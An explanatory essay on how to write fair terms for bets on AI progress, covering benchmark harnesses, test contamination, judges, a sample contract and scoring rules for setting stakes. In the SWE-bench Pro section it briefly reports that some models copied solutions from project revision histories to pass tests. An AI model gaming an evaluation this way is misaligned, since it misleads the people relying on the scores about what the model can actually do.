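A model can have two scores even when a bet's terms fix the benchmark, the edition and the day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. A harness is the software that shows a game to a model and returns its moves. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the benchmark's publisher, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to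 write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets long.

Both figures are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions. OpenAI wanted a test under the conditions in which people use its products, and had argued for this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. Two people who bet in the spring of 2026 on a model reaching 90% could therefore have written careful terms and still be arguing about the result,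 because ARC Prize did not yet publish a second official figure.

Bets that rely on news reports will be harder to settle. The comparison that spread in September set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this comparison without the caveat. The terms should therefore name the publisher's own table and the column to read.

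People who want to control the set-up should describe it in the terms, because a spending limit can exclude the wrong runs. By ARC Prize's figures, every Astra run with the Standard harness cost more than $26,000 and every run with the Provider Adapter cost less than $24,000. A $25,000 limit meant to exclude elaborate set-ups would have excluded the simpler one instead, ruling out all the low scores and keeping all the high ones.

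Marcus and Brundage use a spending limit for a different purpose, which is to protect Brundage from losing because no company saw a market for, say, AI-written obituaries. Their judges are to ask whether AI could do a task at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. However, this means the judges must estimate the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

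The terms should say whether unreleased models count. If the bet is about what the technology can do, they should, but then one side may have to take a company's word for the result. azsantosk borrowed his conditions from a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and dropped its requirement that the AI be open-source, as Christiano and Yudkowsky had done in their own olympiad bet. Bettors who borrow terms without reading them can be surprised by what counts. In 2025 one person bought into a prediction market on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, and was puzzled when a strong result from the model Grok 4 did not move the price. Only prize entries counted, and these had to be open-source and run on about $50 of computing.

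The number of attempts also matters. Alexander and Vitor allowed ten images per scene. When Alexander tried several models in 2022, Google's PARTI drew two scenes correctly within that limit and a third on the eleventh image, as he noted in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*.

### Tests that models have already seen

A model may pass a test because its training data included the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from real bug reports. The model fixes the code, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

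Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected any fix that did not use a function name the problem description never mentioned. A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. A bet on 90% would have been nearly impossible to win if models solved the problems honestly.

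A model might still have scored well from memory, so a bet on a high score would partly have been a bet on how much of the test had leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests needed but the description left out. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

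The best protection against an AI having trained on the test questions is to use a test newer than the model. azsantosk and Vassar's bet did this by requiring the AI to win gold at the most recent olympiad. One reader also wanted to exclude any AI trained on past contest problems. Others objected that human contestants practise on past problems too. Their objection seems right, since the bet was about whether AI could do what the contestants do.

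Alexander and Vitor had no such protection. They published their five descriptions in 2022, so developers had three years to train on them. Marcus made this objection in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He had refused to join the bet for the related reason that a developer can patch any specific known problem without solving the general one. There is no evidence that anyone trained on these five scenes, but the bettors could have removed the doubt by asking a third person to write five new descriptions of the same kind on the day the bet was judged. They might then have argued about whether the new scenes were harder than the old ones.

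### When the measure changes or disappears

Naming a successor in case a benchmark is withdrawn, as people often think of doing, can fail because the successor may turn out to be faulty too. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. It retracted that recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Two reviews described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* had found that 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A bet with the clause "or the replacement that OpenAI recommends" would have switched to SWE-bench Pro in February and been left without a test in July.

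The scores on SWE-bench Pro were also odd. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that failed all of those could score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories.

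An 85% threshold chosen for one benchmark may also be far easier or harder to reach on its successor. It is usually safer to keep the original test for as long as its publisher issues scores and to call off the bet after that. The terms should also define what counts as the end of a test, since anyone can still run the two benchmarks that OpenAI lost confidence in.

Calling off a bet helps whoever was losing, so neither side should be able to do it alone. Caplan and Barnett dealt with this well. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or Caplan's marking was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may exclude the exam and substitute the most recent earlier one. The bet ends without a winner only if Tabarrok excludes more than four exams. Their clause on death is less balanced than a refund, which would have been neutral. If either man dies or becomes unable to carry out the terms, Caplan's heirs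 keep the $500, so Barnett bears the risk of both men's deaths.

### Ending the bet early

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, three months into a three-year bet. He had persuaded Google to run the descriptions through Imagen, an image generator that was not yet open to the public, and counted three correct scenes out of five. Imagen did not produce pictures of people, so he had asked for robots instead, a substitution the original terms did not cover. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. The raters found that only the picture of a cat in a top hat clearly met the terms. They split five to five on the best llama picture, in which the llama was supposed to have a bell on its tail but had something more like a globe. None of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander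 withdrew his claim, and the bet continued.

The terms set a date for the test but had no rule for ending the bet early. A rule that only the side that would have to pay can end the bet early would have prevented the quarrel. Barnett and Besiroglu's early concessions caused no dispute, because nobody had reason to doubt a concession from the side that had to pay.

### Mechanical rules and judges

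Alexander and Vitor's terms still required judgment, even though they set five descriptions, ten images for each and a pass mark of three scenes. Someone had to decide, for example, whether a ball was red. Surge AI's raters tried again in January 2024, and Edwin Chen, who ran the company, reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. He accepted only the farmer and the cat, which left Alexander one scene short.

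Other people had been forecasting Chen's decision. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters had given a 90% chance that a model would succeed to Chen's satisfaction. The chance was 62% on other prediction markets, according to Astral Codex Ten, and some of the losers were furious with Chen. When a judge has real discretion, bettors have to predict the judge's decisions as well as the AI's abilities, and these losers may have forecast the pictures quite well but misjudged how strict Chen would be.

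In June 2025 Alexander ran the descriptions through ChatGPT and got all five scenes right. Gwern agreed that he had won, and was willing to count the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Marcus also agreed, but denied that this meant AI had mastered compositionality. He asked the same model for a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other characters on a stage, and it failed four times in a row. Astral Codex Ten also includes a failed attempt at a fox with lipstick, a ball, a newspaper and a raven. The terms settled who owed the $100 but left the original argument open. Terms strict enough to apply without argument usually cover only a small part of what people disagree about.

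Marcus and Brundage, by contrast, wanted to know whether AI had become general, so they chose broad tasks and gave the judging panel wide discretion. Six of the ten tasks are at the level of an ordinary adult or an expert, and four are at the limit of human ability. Brundage needs eight to win, so he needs at least two of those four, which are Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre discoveries and the translation of published proofs into a form that software can check. Only the last has a countable test, which a later clarification by Marcus and Brundage sets at 20 successes on 20 papers. The clarification also limits how many extra pages of mathematics the AI may need to consult, but leaves the number to be announced. Brundage therefore can't win unless the panel judges a book, screenplay or discovery by an AI to be of prize-winning calibre. The published terms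 don't name the panel's members.

The bet has more than a year to run. Soon after it was announced, the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. In his review of 2025, Marcus judged that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". Marcus drew up most of the list, so his uncertainty suggests that the panel will have trouble deciding which tasks have been solved. Marcus (2026) returned to the list in September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, while arguing that machines still struggle with many things that smart people can do.

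Forecasters can have this trouble even without an opponent. In January 2026 the AI blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer its author thought the forecast had clearly failed, but on a closer look found the result ambiguous.

Caplan and Barnett's arrangement lies between the two extremes. Caplan marks the exams himself, even though he loses $500 if the marks are high. But he has to use the same scale as for his students, and Barnett can appeal. Tabarrok, a colleague of Caplan's, can remove an exam but can't change a grade, so his discretion is narrow and easy to predict. Caplan and Barnett could easily have improved the terms by mixing the AI's answers with the students' and having Caplan mark them all without knowing which were which.

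Most bettors can copy the general plan, in which a mechanical rule decides the ordinary case and a judge acts only if the rule gives no answer. It helps to add a sentence on what the bet is meant to find out, so the judge has a basis for deciding cases that nobody foresaw. The terms should also name a substitute judge. When a newer model seemed to have met Alexander's terms in late 2024, he tried to reach Chen for a ruling and got no reply.

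### A contract for Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben have a public number to bet on, so they need a judge less than they need a rule about Epoch's re-estimation of old scores. Between the two Epoch tables compared earlier, Gemini 3 Pro lost 0.93 points and GPT-5.2 gained 1.28, an average shift of about 1.1. A shift of that size changes the result of the bet only if the top score is within 1.1 points of 190, on the side from which the shift carries it across. The chance of this is roughly the size of the shift times the probability density at 190, which is the probability per point there:

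for Ana, 1.1 × 0.050 ≈ 5.5%

for Ben, 1.1 × 0.030 ≈ 3.3%

Ana's figure is higher because her forecast peaks at 190. By these estimates, the choice of edition would decide the outcome of between one in thirty and one in eighteen bets. Two models are a small sample, and a new model with few results might move further. The risk is large enough to justify a line in the contract specifying the edition.

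| Line | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Ana wins if the highest score in Epoch AI's general ECI table is 190 or more at midnight UTC at the end of 31 December 2027. Otherwise Ben wins. The purpose is to find out how fast the index rises. |
| 2. Reading | Both save a copy of the table that night. They use the scores to the last published decimal and ignore the intervals around them. |
| 3. Systems | Every model with a score in that table counts, whether or not the public can use it. The bet adds no limit on tools or spending. |
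| 4. Re-estimation | The edition in force at the deadline decides. Earlier and later editions do not count. If Epoch changes the scale, Ana and Ben convert the score back, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. |
| 5. Faulty tests | Epoch's treatment of cheating, leaked answers and faulty benchmarks stands, as it is at the deadline. |
| 6. No table | If Epoch has stopped publishing the table, the last edition since 1 November 2027 decides. If there is none, the bet is off and nobody pays. |
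| 7. Judge | Their friend Clara decides only what lines 1 to 6 leave open, in writing and within 30 days. If she can't, David does. |
| 8. Payment | Ana pays $100 or Ben pays $300, by bank transfer within 30 days of the result. Either may concede and pay early. Neither may claim a win early. |

Under line 4, if a model scores 191 in the summer of 2027 but a refit lowers it to 189 by December, Ana loses unless another model scores higher. She may find this unfair, but she could also win because a refit raised a 189 to 191, and both of them gave their probabilities for the score at the end of the year. Under line 3, a model released on 29 December doesn't count if it has no score by the deadline. They could have waited a month for late results, but then they would have had to separate the new scores from any other changes Epoch made in January.

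The conversion in line 4 uses the two models that define the present scale:

score on the old scale = 130 + 20 × (new score − new score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (new score of GPT-5 − new score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

If Epoch changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 100 and GPT-5's to 200, a top score of 390 would convert to 130 + 20 × (390 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100) = 188, and Ben would win.

Ana and Ben chose the date in line 6 because an old table favours Ben. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises a little over two points in two months. Ana can accept a handicap of that size because the index is unlikely to end. If the last table dated from June, the handicap would be about seven points, nearly the whole gap between their medians.

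## Setting the odds and the size of the bet

In Ana and Ben's contract, Ben puts up $3 for every $1 from Ana, but both would expect to gain at any odds between 1:1 and about 5.3:1. Friends in this position often split the difference. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, call this a gentleman's bet. For example, if one person thinks an event has a 20% chance and the other thinks 30%, they bet at the odds for 25%. The midpoint between Ana's 50% and Ben's 16% is 33%, so for a winner-takes-all pot of $100, Ana puts in $33 and Ben $67, and each expects to gain $17.

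The word "gentleman" matters because each person can gain by misstating their probability. Suppose Ben gives his 16% first, and Ana then says 20% instead of her real 50%. The midpoint falls to 18%, so Ana puts in $18 and stands to win $82. By her real probability, she now expects to gain $32, while Ben expects to gain only $2. Ben has the same incentive to move his figure towards Ana's. If both do this, their stated probabilities may cross, and they may end up with no bet, or each on the wrong side of one, despite a real disagreement of 34 points.

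They could instead let one person name the odds and the other choose a side. But if Ana doesn't know which side Ben will take, the only safe odds are those that match her own estimate of 50%, and at those odds she expects to gain nothing. Traders avoid this problem by quoting two prices. Ana could offer to buy at 40% and sell at 60%, which leaves her a margin either way, but she and Ben would have no bet if his estimate was 45%.

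### A small bet at every price

In *Even Odds*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant keeps the midpoint odds but sets the stakes so that neither person has a reason to misreport and both have the same expected gain. He found these stakes by solving a differential equation, but they can also be derived more simply.

Ana and Ben could choose from a series of small bets, one priced at each whole percentage, each with a pot of 50 cents. At the 40% price, the believer puts in 20 cents, the doubter puts in 30, and the winner takes the pot. Ana puts the probability at 50%, so she wants the believer's side of every bet priced below that. Ben puts it at 16%, so he wants the doubter's side of every bet priced above that. They make the bets they both want, which are those priced between 16% and 50%.

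If Ana says 20%, she still gets the contracts between 16% and 20% but misses those between 20% and 50%, each of which she would expect to profit from. If she says 60%, she adds contracts that cost more than she thinks they are worth. Her statement decides which contracts she buys but doesn't change their prices, so she does best to tell the truth whatever Ben says.

To get exact stakes, let the contracts become infinitely thin, with pots that add up to 2M over the whole range from 0 to 1. Call the believer's probability of the event a and the doubter's b. At price x, the believer pays the share x of the pot and the doubter pays 1 − x, so

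believer's stake = ∫ 2Mx dx, from b to a = M(a² − b²)

doubter's stake = ∫ 2M(1 − x) dx, from b to a = M((1 − b)² − (1 − a)²)

Garrabrant uses the probability that each person gives to their own side being right. With p = a for the believer and q = 1 − b for the doubter, the stakes are

believer: M(p² − (1 − q)²)

doubter: M(q² − (1 − p)²)

Nobody stakes more than M, and a bettor stakes that much only when one side is certain that the event will happen and the other is certain that it won't. The contracts priced between b and a cost (a + b)/2 on average, so the odds are the same as in the gentleman's bet. The only difference is that the size of the bet now depends on what the two people say.

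The believer expects to gain 2M(a − x) per unit of price at each x, which adds up to M(a − b)². The doubter's expected gain adds up to the same amount. If the believer says r instead of a, the expected gain becomes

M(a − b)² − M(r − a)²

The second term is the cost of misreporting, which is zero only when r equals a. This holds for a risk-neutral bettor, who cares only about the average gain.

### What the rule pays

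A commenter on *Even Odds* gave a version that is easier to remember. Each person puts in the square of their surprise, and then they swap. Surprise is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, so its square is the Brier score. If the event happens, the believer pays M(1 − a)² and the doubter pays M(1 − b)², and the difference is the doubter's stake. Unlike an ordinary bet, which rewards whoever was on the right side, this one pays according to how much better one forecast was than the other.

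With a cap of $25, the rule gives these stakes.

| Disagreement | Believer's probability | Doubter's probability | Believer stakes | Doubter stakes | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant's own example | 99% | 67% | $13.28 | $2.72 | $2.56 |
| Ana and Ben on a score of 190 | 50% | 16% | $5.61 | $11.39 | $2.89 |
| Ana and Ben on a score of 186 | 69% | 31% | $9.50 | $9.50 | $3.61 |
| The olympiad bet | 16% | 8% | $0.48 | $3.52 | $0.16 |

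The last row uses Yudkowsky's and Christiano's probabilities for a gold medal. The believer's stake is 25 × (0.16² − 0.08²) = $0.48, and the doubter's is 25 × (0.92² − 0.84²) = $3.52.

Ana and Ben do better with a threshold of 186, halfway between their medians, than with the 190 in their contract. Ana gives the score a 69% chance of reaching 186, and Ben gives it 31%. Each therefore stakes 25 × (0.69² − 0.31²) = $9.50, so they bet at even money. Their probabilities also differ by 38 points at 186, compared with 34 at 190.

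Small disagreements produce very small bets because the expected gain depends on the square of the gap between the two probabilities. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, but they were only eight percentage points apart, so each side expected to gain only 16 cents. The rule is especially weak near certainty, where someone who says 99.999% when they should say 99% loses a quarter of a cent on average. People who disagree about rare events need a much larger cap if they want the money to matter.

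### Fixing the cap first

The organiser of one betting thread reported that two prominent users refused to use the rule again because their bet was much smaller than they had expected. The organiser then scaled up the stakes so that each person's declared maximum was the most they could lose given their stated probability.

This change gives people a new reason to lie. Someone who says 69% can never stake more than 0.69² of M, so a declared maximum of $25 makes M about $52.50. Saying 50% instead lowers the limit to a quarter of M, so the same $25 makes M $100. If Ana's figure sets the scale for her bet with Ben on 186, she expects to gain $7.58 by saying 69% and $10.83 by saying 50%.

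Raising the stakes after the calculation causes the same problem. In an example from *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, Artem gives rain an 80% chance, Baani gives it 60%, and their cap is $10.

| | Artem stakes | Baani stakes | Artem really expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artem says 80% | $2.80 | $1.20 | $0.40 |
| Artem says 65% | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.18 |
| Artem says 65%, then both stakes rise tenfold | $6.25 | $3.75 | $1.75 |

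Artem says 65%, then suggests multiplying the tiny stakes by ten. The small stakes were his penalty for lying, so multiplying them removes it. Baani sees no harm in this, since a bet that favours her still favours her at ten times the size. Artem doesn't even need to risk more money than an honest bettor would. If they multiply the stakes by about 4.5, he puts up the same $2.80 as in the honest bet and expects to gain $0.78 instead of $0.40. He has given up the more expensive of the small contracts and bought several copies of the cheaper ones.

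People find this hard to see because they tend to judge a bet by its odds. The same post describes a poll of 34 people in two rationality chat groups. They had to imagine that they gave an event an 80% chance and choose between two bets on it without knowing the amounts. One bet staked three parts to win two, and the other staked three parts to win one. Eighteen people chose the better odds and nobody chose the worse ones. Only five gave the right answer, which was that they couldn't choose without more information. The bet at worse odds has the higher expected gain if its stake is more than five times as large.

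So two bettors should agree on M before either gives a probability or strongly hints at one, and then accept the resulting stakes. Ana and Ben already know each other's forecasts, so they would be wise to use a cap they also use for other bets. A rough guide in the post is to set M at four times the amount one would usually like to win or lose. If two people want different caps, they can use the lower one.

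The bettors should also rule out further bets on the same question. In Garrabrant's example, the two people have $50 between them and stake only $16. One commenter pointed out that they could use the rest for a second bet, and that someone who expects a second bet has a reason to misreport their probability in the first.

The rule extends to larger groups if each person receives M times the amount by which the others' average Brier score exceeds their own. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) describes schemes of this kind. If a third person, Maya, joins Ana and Ben and gives 50% to a score of 186, she wins 90 cents whatever happens, because her moderate forecast always gets a lower Brier score than the average of their two scores. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) lets people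 put up different amounts and still gain nothing by lying, provided they choose the amounts before making their predictions. For two people, its formula gives the Even Odds payments with M equal to the product of the two amounts divided by their sum. Amounts of $25 and $100 give an M of $20, so the richer person still can't force a large bet on the poorer one.

### How much of one's wealth to risk

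Even Odds leaves open how large a cap a person can afford. The usual starting point is the Kelly rule, which maximises the average growth rate of a gambler's wealth over many bets. If a bettor has probability p of winning, and wins b dollars for each dollar staked, the share of wealth to stake is

f = p − (1 − p)/b

At even money, b is 1 and the share is 2p − 1. For Ana's 69%, the share is 38%, so if she has $20,000 she should bet $7,600.

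The formula follows from the way that gains and losses compound. At even money, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the average growth of its logarithm is

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is largest at f = 2p − 1. Beyond that point, larger bets still raise her average gain in dollars, but they slow the growth of her wealth because a big loss takes a long time to win back.

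The calculation treats 69% as the true chance, but Ana can't be sure that it is. If the true chance is 59%, a long series of even-money bets at 38% of her wealth would slowly shrink it, even though each bet has a positive expected gain in dollars. Aldous and Bruss approximate the growth rate of wealth as 2(δ² − ξ²) for even-money bets on events with a chance near 50%, where the true chance is 50% plus δ and the bettor's estimate is off by ξ. An overestimate as large as δ therefore reduces the growth rate to zero.

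Ana has a particular reason to doubt her figure, which is that Ben is willing to bet against it. For gentleman's bets, Aldous and Bruss show that the more accurate forecaster gains on average, in proportion to the difference between the two people's squared errors. Under Even Odds this becomes

Ana's average gain = M × (Ben's mean squared error − Ana's mean squared error)

where an error is the distance between a stated probability and the true one. If Ana is typically off by 10 points and Ben by 20, she gains 75 cents a bet with a cap of $25. If they are equally accurate, she gains nothing on average, even though both of them expect $3.61 on the 186 question. Someone with no record of forecasting better than their opponent should probably give little weight to the gain that they expect.

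Many gamblers deal with this by using fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, such as a half or a quarter. With half-Kelly, Ana would stake 19% of her wealth. If her 69% was right, she would still get about three-quarters of the maximum growth, with swings half as large. Half-Kelly gives the same stake as full Kelly with a probability moved halfway to the one the odds imply. For Ana, that is 59.5%, so her stake would be almost ideal if the true chance was 59%.

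The case for betting less isn't settled in general. In preliminary work, Aldous and Bruss found it difficult to improve the growth rate by adjusting the Kelly stake for errors in the bettor's probability. But their model assumes that estimates are too low as often as they are too high. People who bet with friends choose the questions they feel most confident about, so their errors probably lean towards overconfidence.

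Bets on AI progress also differ from the long series of bets Kelly had in mind because they are few, they tie up money for years, and many of them depend on the overall pace of progress. If Ana applied the formula separately to three bets like this one, she would stake 114% of her wealth. She would do better to treat all her bets on fast progress as one large bet and take the Kelly amount as an upper limit. A friendly bet of $9.50 is far below that limit.

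### Bettors who dislike risk

The proof that honest reporting is a bettor's best strategy under Even Odds assumes that the bettor is indifferent to risk, and most people are not. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, illustrate the problem with the example of an investor who pays an analyst $100 × (1 − Brier score) for a forecast. The analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, which averages $81.25. A report of 50% pays $75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain $75.

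In a bet under Even Odds, the safe report is the opponent's figure, because two people who state the same probability have no bet. A risk-averse Ana therefore moves her report from 69% towards Ben's 31%, and moves it further when the cap is larger. Suppose she values money by its logarithm, as a Kelly bettor does, and knows that Ben will say 31%. Her best report is then about 57% if the cap equals her whole wealth and 68.8% if the cap is 1% of her wealth, which is close enough to her real belief for practical purposes. Lambert and colleagues likewise defend their assumption of risk neutrality on the ground that people bet small amounts.

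For larger sums, the payments have to change. If the investor knew exactly how much the analyst disliked risk, she could choose payments whose value to the analyst, rather than their dollar amount, followed the score. Friends don't know this about each other, but they can pay in lottery tickets, which doesn't require knowing it. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) describes a fixed prize with a chance of winning that depends on the forecast. After the outcome, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins if their Brier score is below it, so the chance of winning is 1 minus the Brier score. Because there are only two possible payments, anyone who prefers the larger one wants the best chance of getting it, whatever they think about risk, and reporting honestly gives them that chance.

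Ana and Ben could adapt this by putting in $25 each and drawing lots for the $50 once the outcome is known. Ana's chance of winning would be one half plus half the difference between Ben's Brier score and hers. On the 186 question, she would have a 69% chance of winning the pot if the score reaches 186 and a 31% chance if it doesn't. Each expects to gain $3.61, as under Even Odds, but each risks $25 instead of $9.50, and the standard deviation of the payoff rises from about $9 to about $25. The lottery would lead a risk-averse person to report honestly, but the added risk might also lead that person to refuse the bet.

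Experiments on lottery payment have had mixed results. Hossain and Okui had 153 students in Japan predict the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they knew, so the correct probability was clear. The students were typically about 10 percentage points off with lottery payment and 13 with quadratic payment, which pays money according to the squared error. More risk-averse students reported probabilities closer to 50% under quadratic payment, but risk aversion made no clear difference under lottery payment, as the theory predicts. However, Hossain and Okui cite a 1999 experiment by Reinhard Selten and colleagues in which lottery payment did much worse than money.

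Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found a different problem. They told students the exact chance that a computer would choose a red urn, asked them to report it, and paid them by lottery, with an $8 prize. They told all the students that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning, but showed only some of them the numbers behind that claim.

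| What students saw | Reports that differed from the known chance |
|---|---|
| Their chances of winning for each report | 41.5% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |
| No figures | 21.7% |

The students who saw the figures without the calculator tended to move their reports towards 50%, and their measured risk aversion did not explain it. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports 70% lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, but raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn turns out to be blue. That may feel like a worthwhile safeguard. One student wrote that they mostly stayed at 50% because this gave a 75% chance of the prize in either case.

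These results are compatible because Hossain and Okui compared lottery payment with quadratic payment, while Danz and colleagues compared lottery payment with and without the figures. Paying in lottery tickets may therefore work better than paying in money and still distort reports. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) lists several studies in the dispute and favours lottery payment. However, according to the newsletter post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that elaborate payment schemes did not always produce better answers online than simply asking.

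Even Odds has the same weakness that Danz and colleagues found in the lottery. With a cap of $25, Ana loses only 25 cents on average if she misstates her probability by ten points. The rule removes her reason to lie but gives her little reason to spend an evening improving her estimate. For two friends with a small cap, the lottery adds complexity and luck without correcting much, so they may as well pay in money.

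Motives from outside the bet can distort reports under either method. If Ana owns shares in an AI company, she will probably be richer if the index reaches 186. An extra dollar would then be worth less to her than if progress were slow, so she has a reason to understate her probability. Hossain and Okui note that no scoring rule can correct for such an outside stake without full knowledge of how the person values money. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* models forecasters who want to beat a rival as well as score well. In the model, they typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

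## Reducing the part that luck plays

Luck still matters a good deal even when the odds are fair and the probabilities are honest. If Ana and Ben make an even-money bet on a score of 186, the one with the wrong forecast still wins about 31% of the time. They can't wait for hundreds of results, so they need to learn more from each one.

Bettors also have practical reasons to reduce luck. When the payoff depends less on luck, each can expect the same gain while risking sums that would hurt less to lose. They are also less likely to quarrel, because a marginal event no longer decides the whole stake. In Alexander and Vitor's bet, the stake depended for a while on the colour of some basketballs.

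A bet with little luck in it can be dull, and a dull bet may attract nobody. In August 2026, the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) put $300,000 on a single event. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth of 14% would pay the same as growth of 2%. A contract that paid for each tenth of a percentage point of growth would have been harder to explain, and onlookers would probably have learned less about each side's confidence.

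Some bettors also need the variance. Remmelt, the LessWrong user who offered odds on an AI market crash, has a bet on one that runs to the end of 2026. According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he pays $5,000 if there is no crash and receives $25,000 if there is one. He treats the bet as a hedge because, after a crash, he wants to fund organisers who would resist the weakened AI companies. A contract that paid him a little in every mediocre year would be much less useful to him.

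### How much evidence one question gives

Evidence can be measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds on one view against another. Christiano used this unit for his olympiad bet with Yudkowsky, in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He calculated that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of epistemic credit, meaning extra weight for his views, because Yudkowsky's probability of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. Without a gold medal, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

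To find out what a question is worth in advance, weight these amounts by how likely they are. If the true probability is p and the other forecaster says q, the expected evidence for the right forecast is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the olympiad bet this gives

if 16% is right: 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 = 0.050 bits

if 8% is right: 0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.041 bits

Reaching odds of 10:1 takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of evidence. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent many hours finding this one question, and they would need about 67 independent questions like it to reach those odds if Yudkowsky was right, or about 82 if Christiano was.

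| Question | The two forecasts | Expected bits | Questions needed for 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8% and 16% | 0.04–0.05 | 67–82 |
| Top ECI score of 190 or more | 16% and 50% | 0.37–0.45 | 7–9 |
| Top ECI score of 186 or more | 31% and 69% | 0.45 | 7–8 |
| Any event | 30% and 70% | 0.49 | 7 |
| The exact ECI score | Medians of 182 and 190 | 0.72 | 5 |

Disagreements about likely events tend to be worth more than disagreements about unlikely ones, as Christiano also guessed. If one person says 40% and the other says 80%, their probabilities differ by a factor of two, as in the olympiad bet, but the question is worth about half a bit, roughly ten times as much as the olympiad question.

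These figures are upper limits on what an onlooker should conclude, because they assume that one of the two forecasts is exactly right and that each fully expresses its author's view of the world. One commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight after a gold medal would be far too strong, and proposed multiplying it by about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, noting that the bet compared a few hours of his own thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, which is poor evidence about whose model of AI is correct. He called such updates slow going and wished for "a bigger portfolio of bets".

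Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, describes a similar measure for larger groups. Before a question resolves, Mantic calculates how far each forecaster would score above or below the group's average under every possible outcome, and how widely those differences vary. In Mantic's units, hundredths of a bit, Yudkowsky would finish 50 points above the two men's average after a gold medal, and Christiano would finish about 7 above it otherwise. On the 186 question, whichever of Ana and Ben scored higher would finish 58 points above their average whatever happened.

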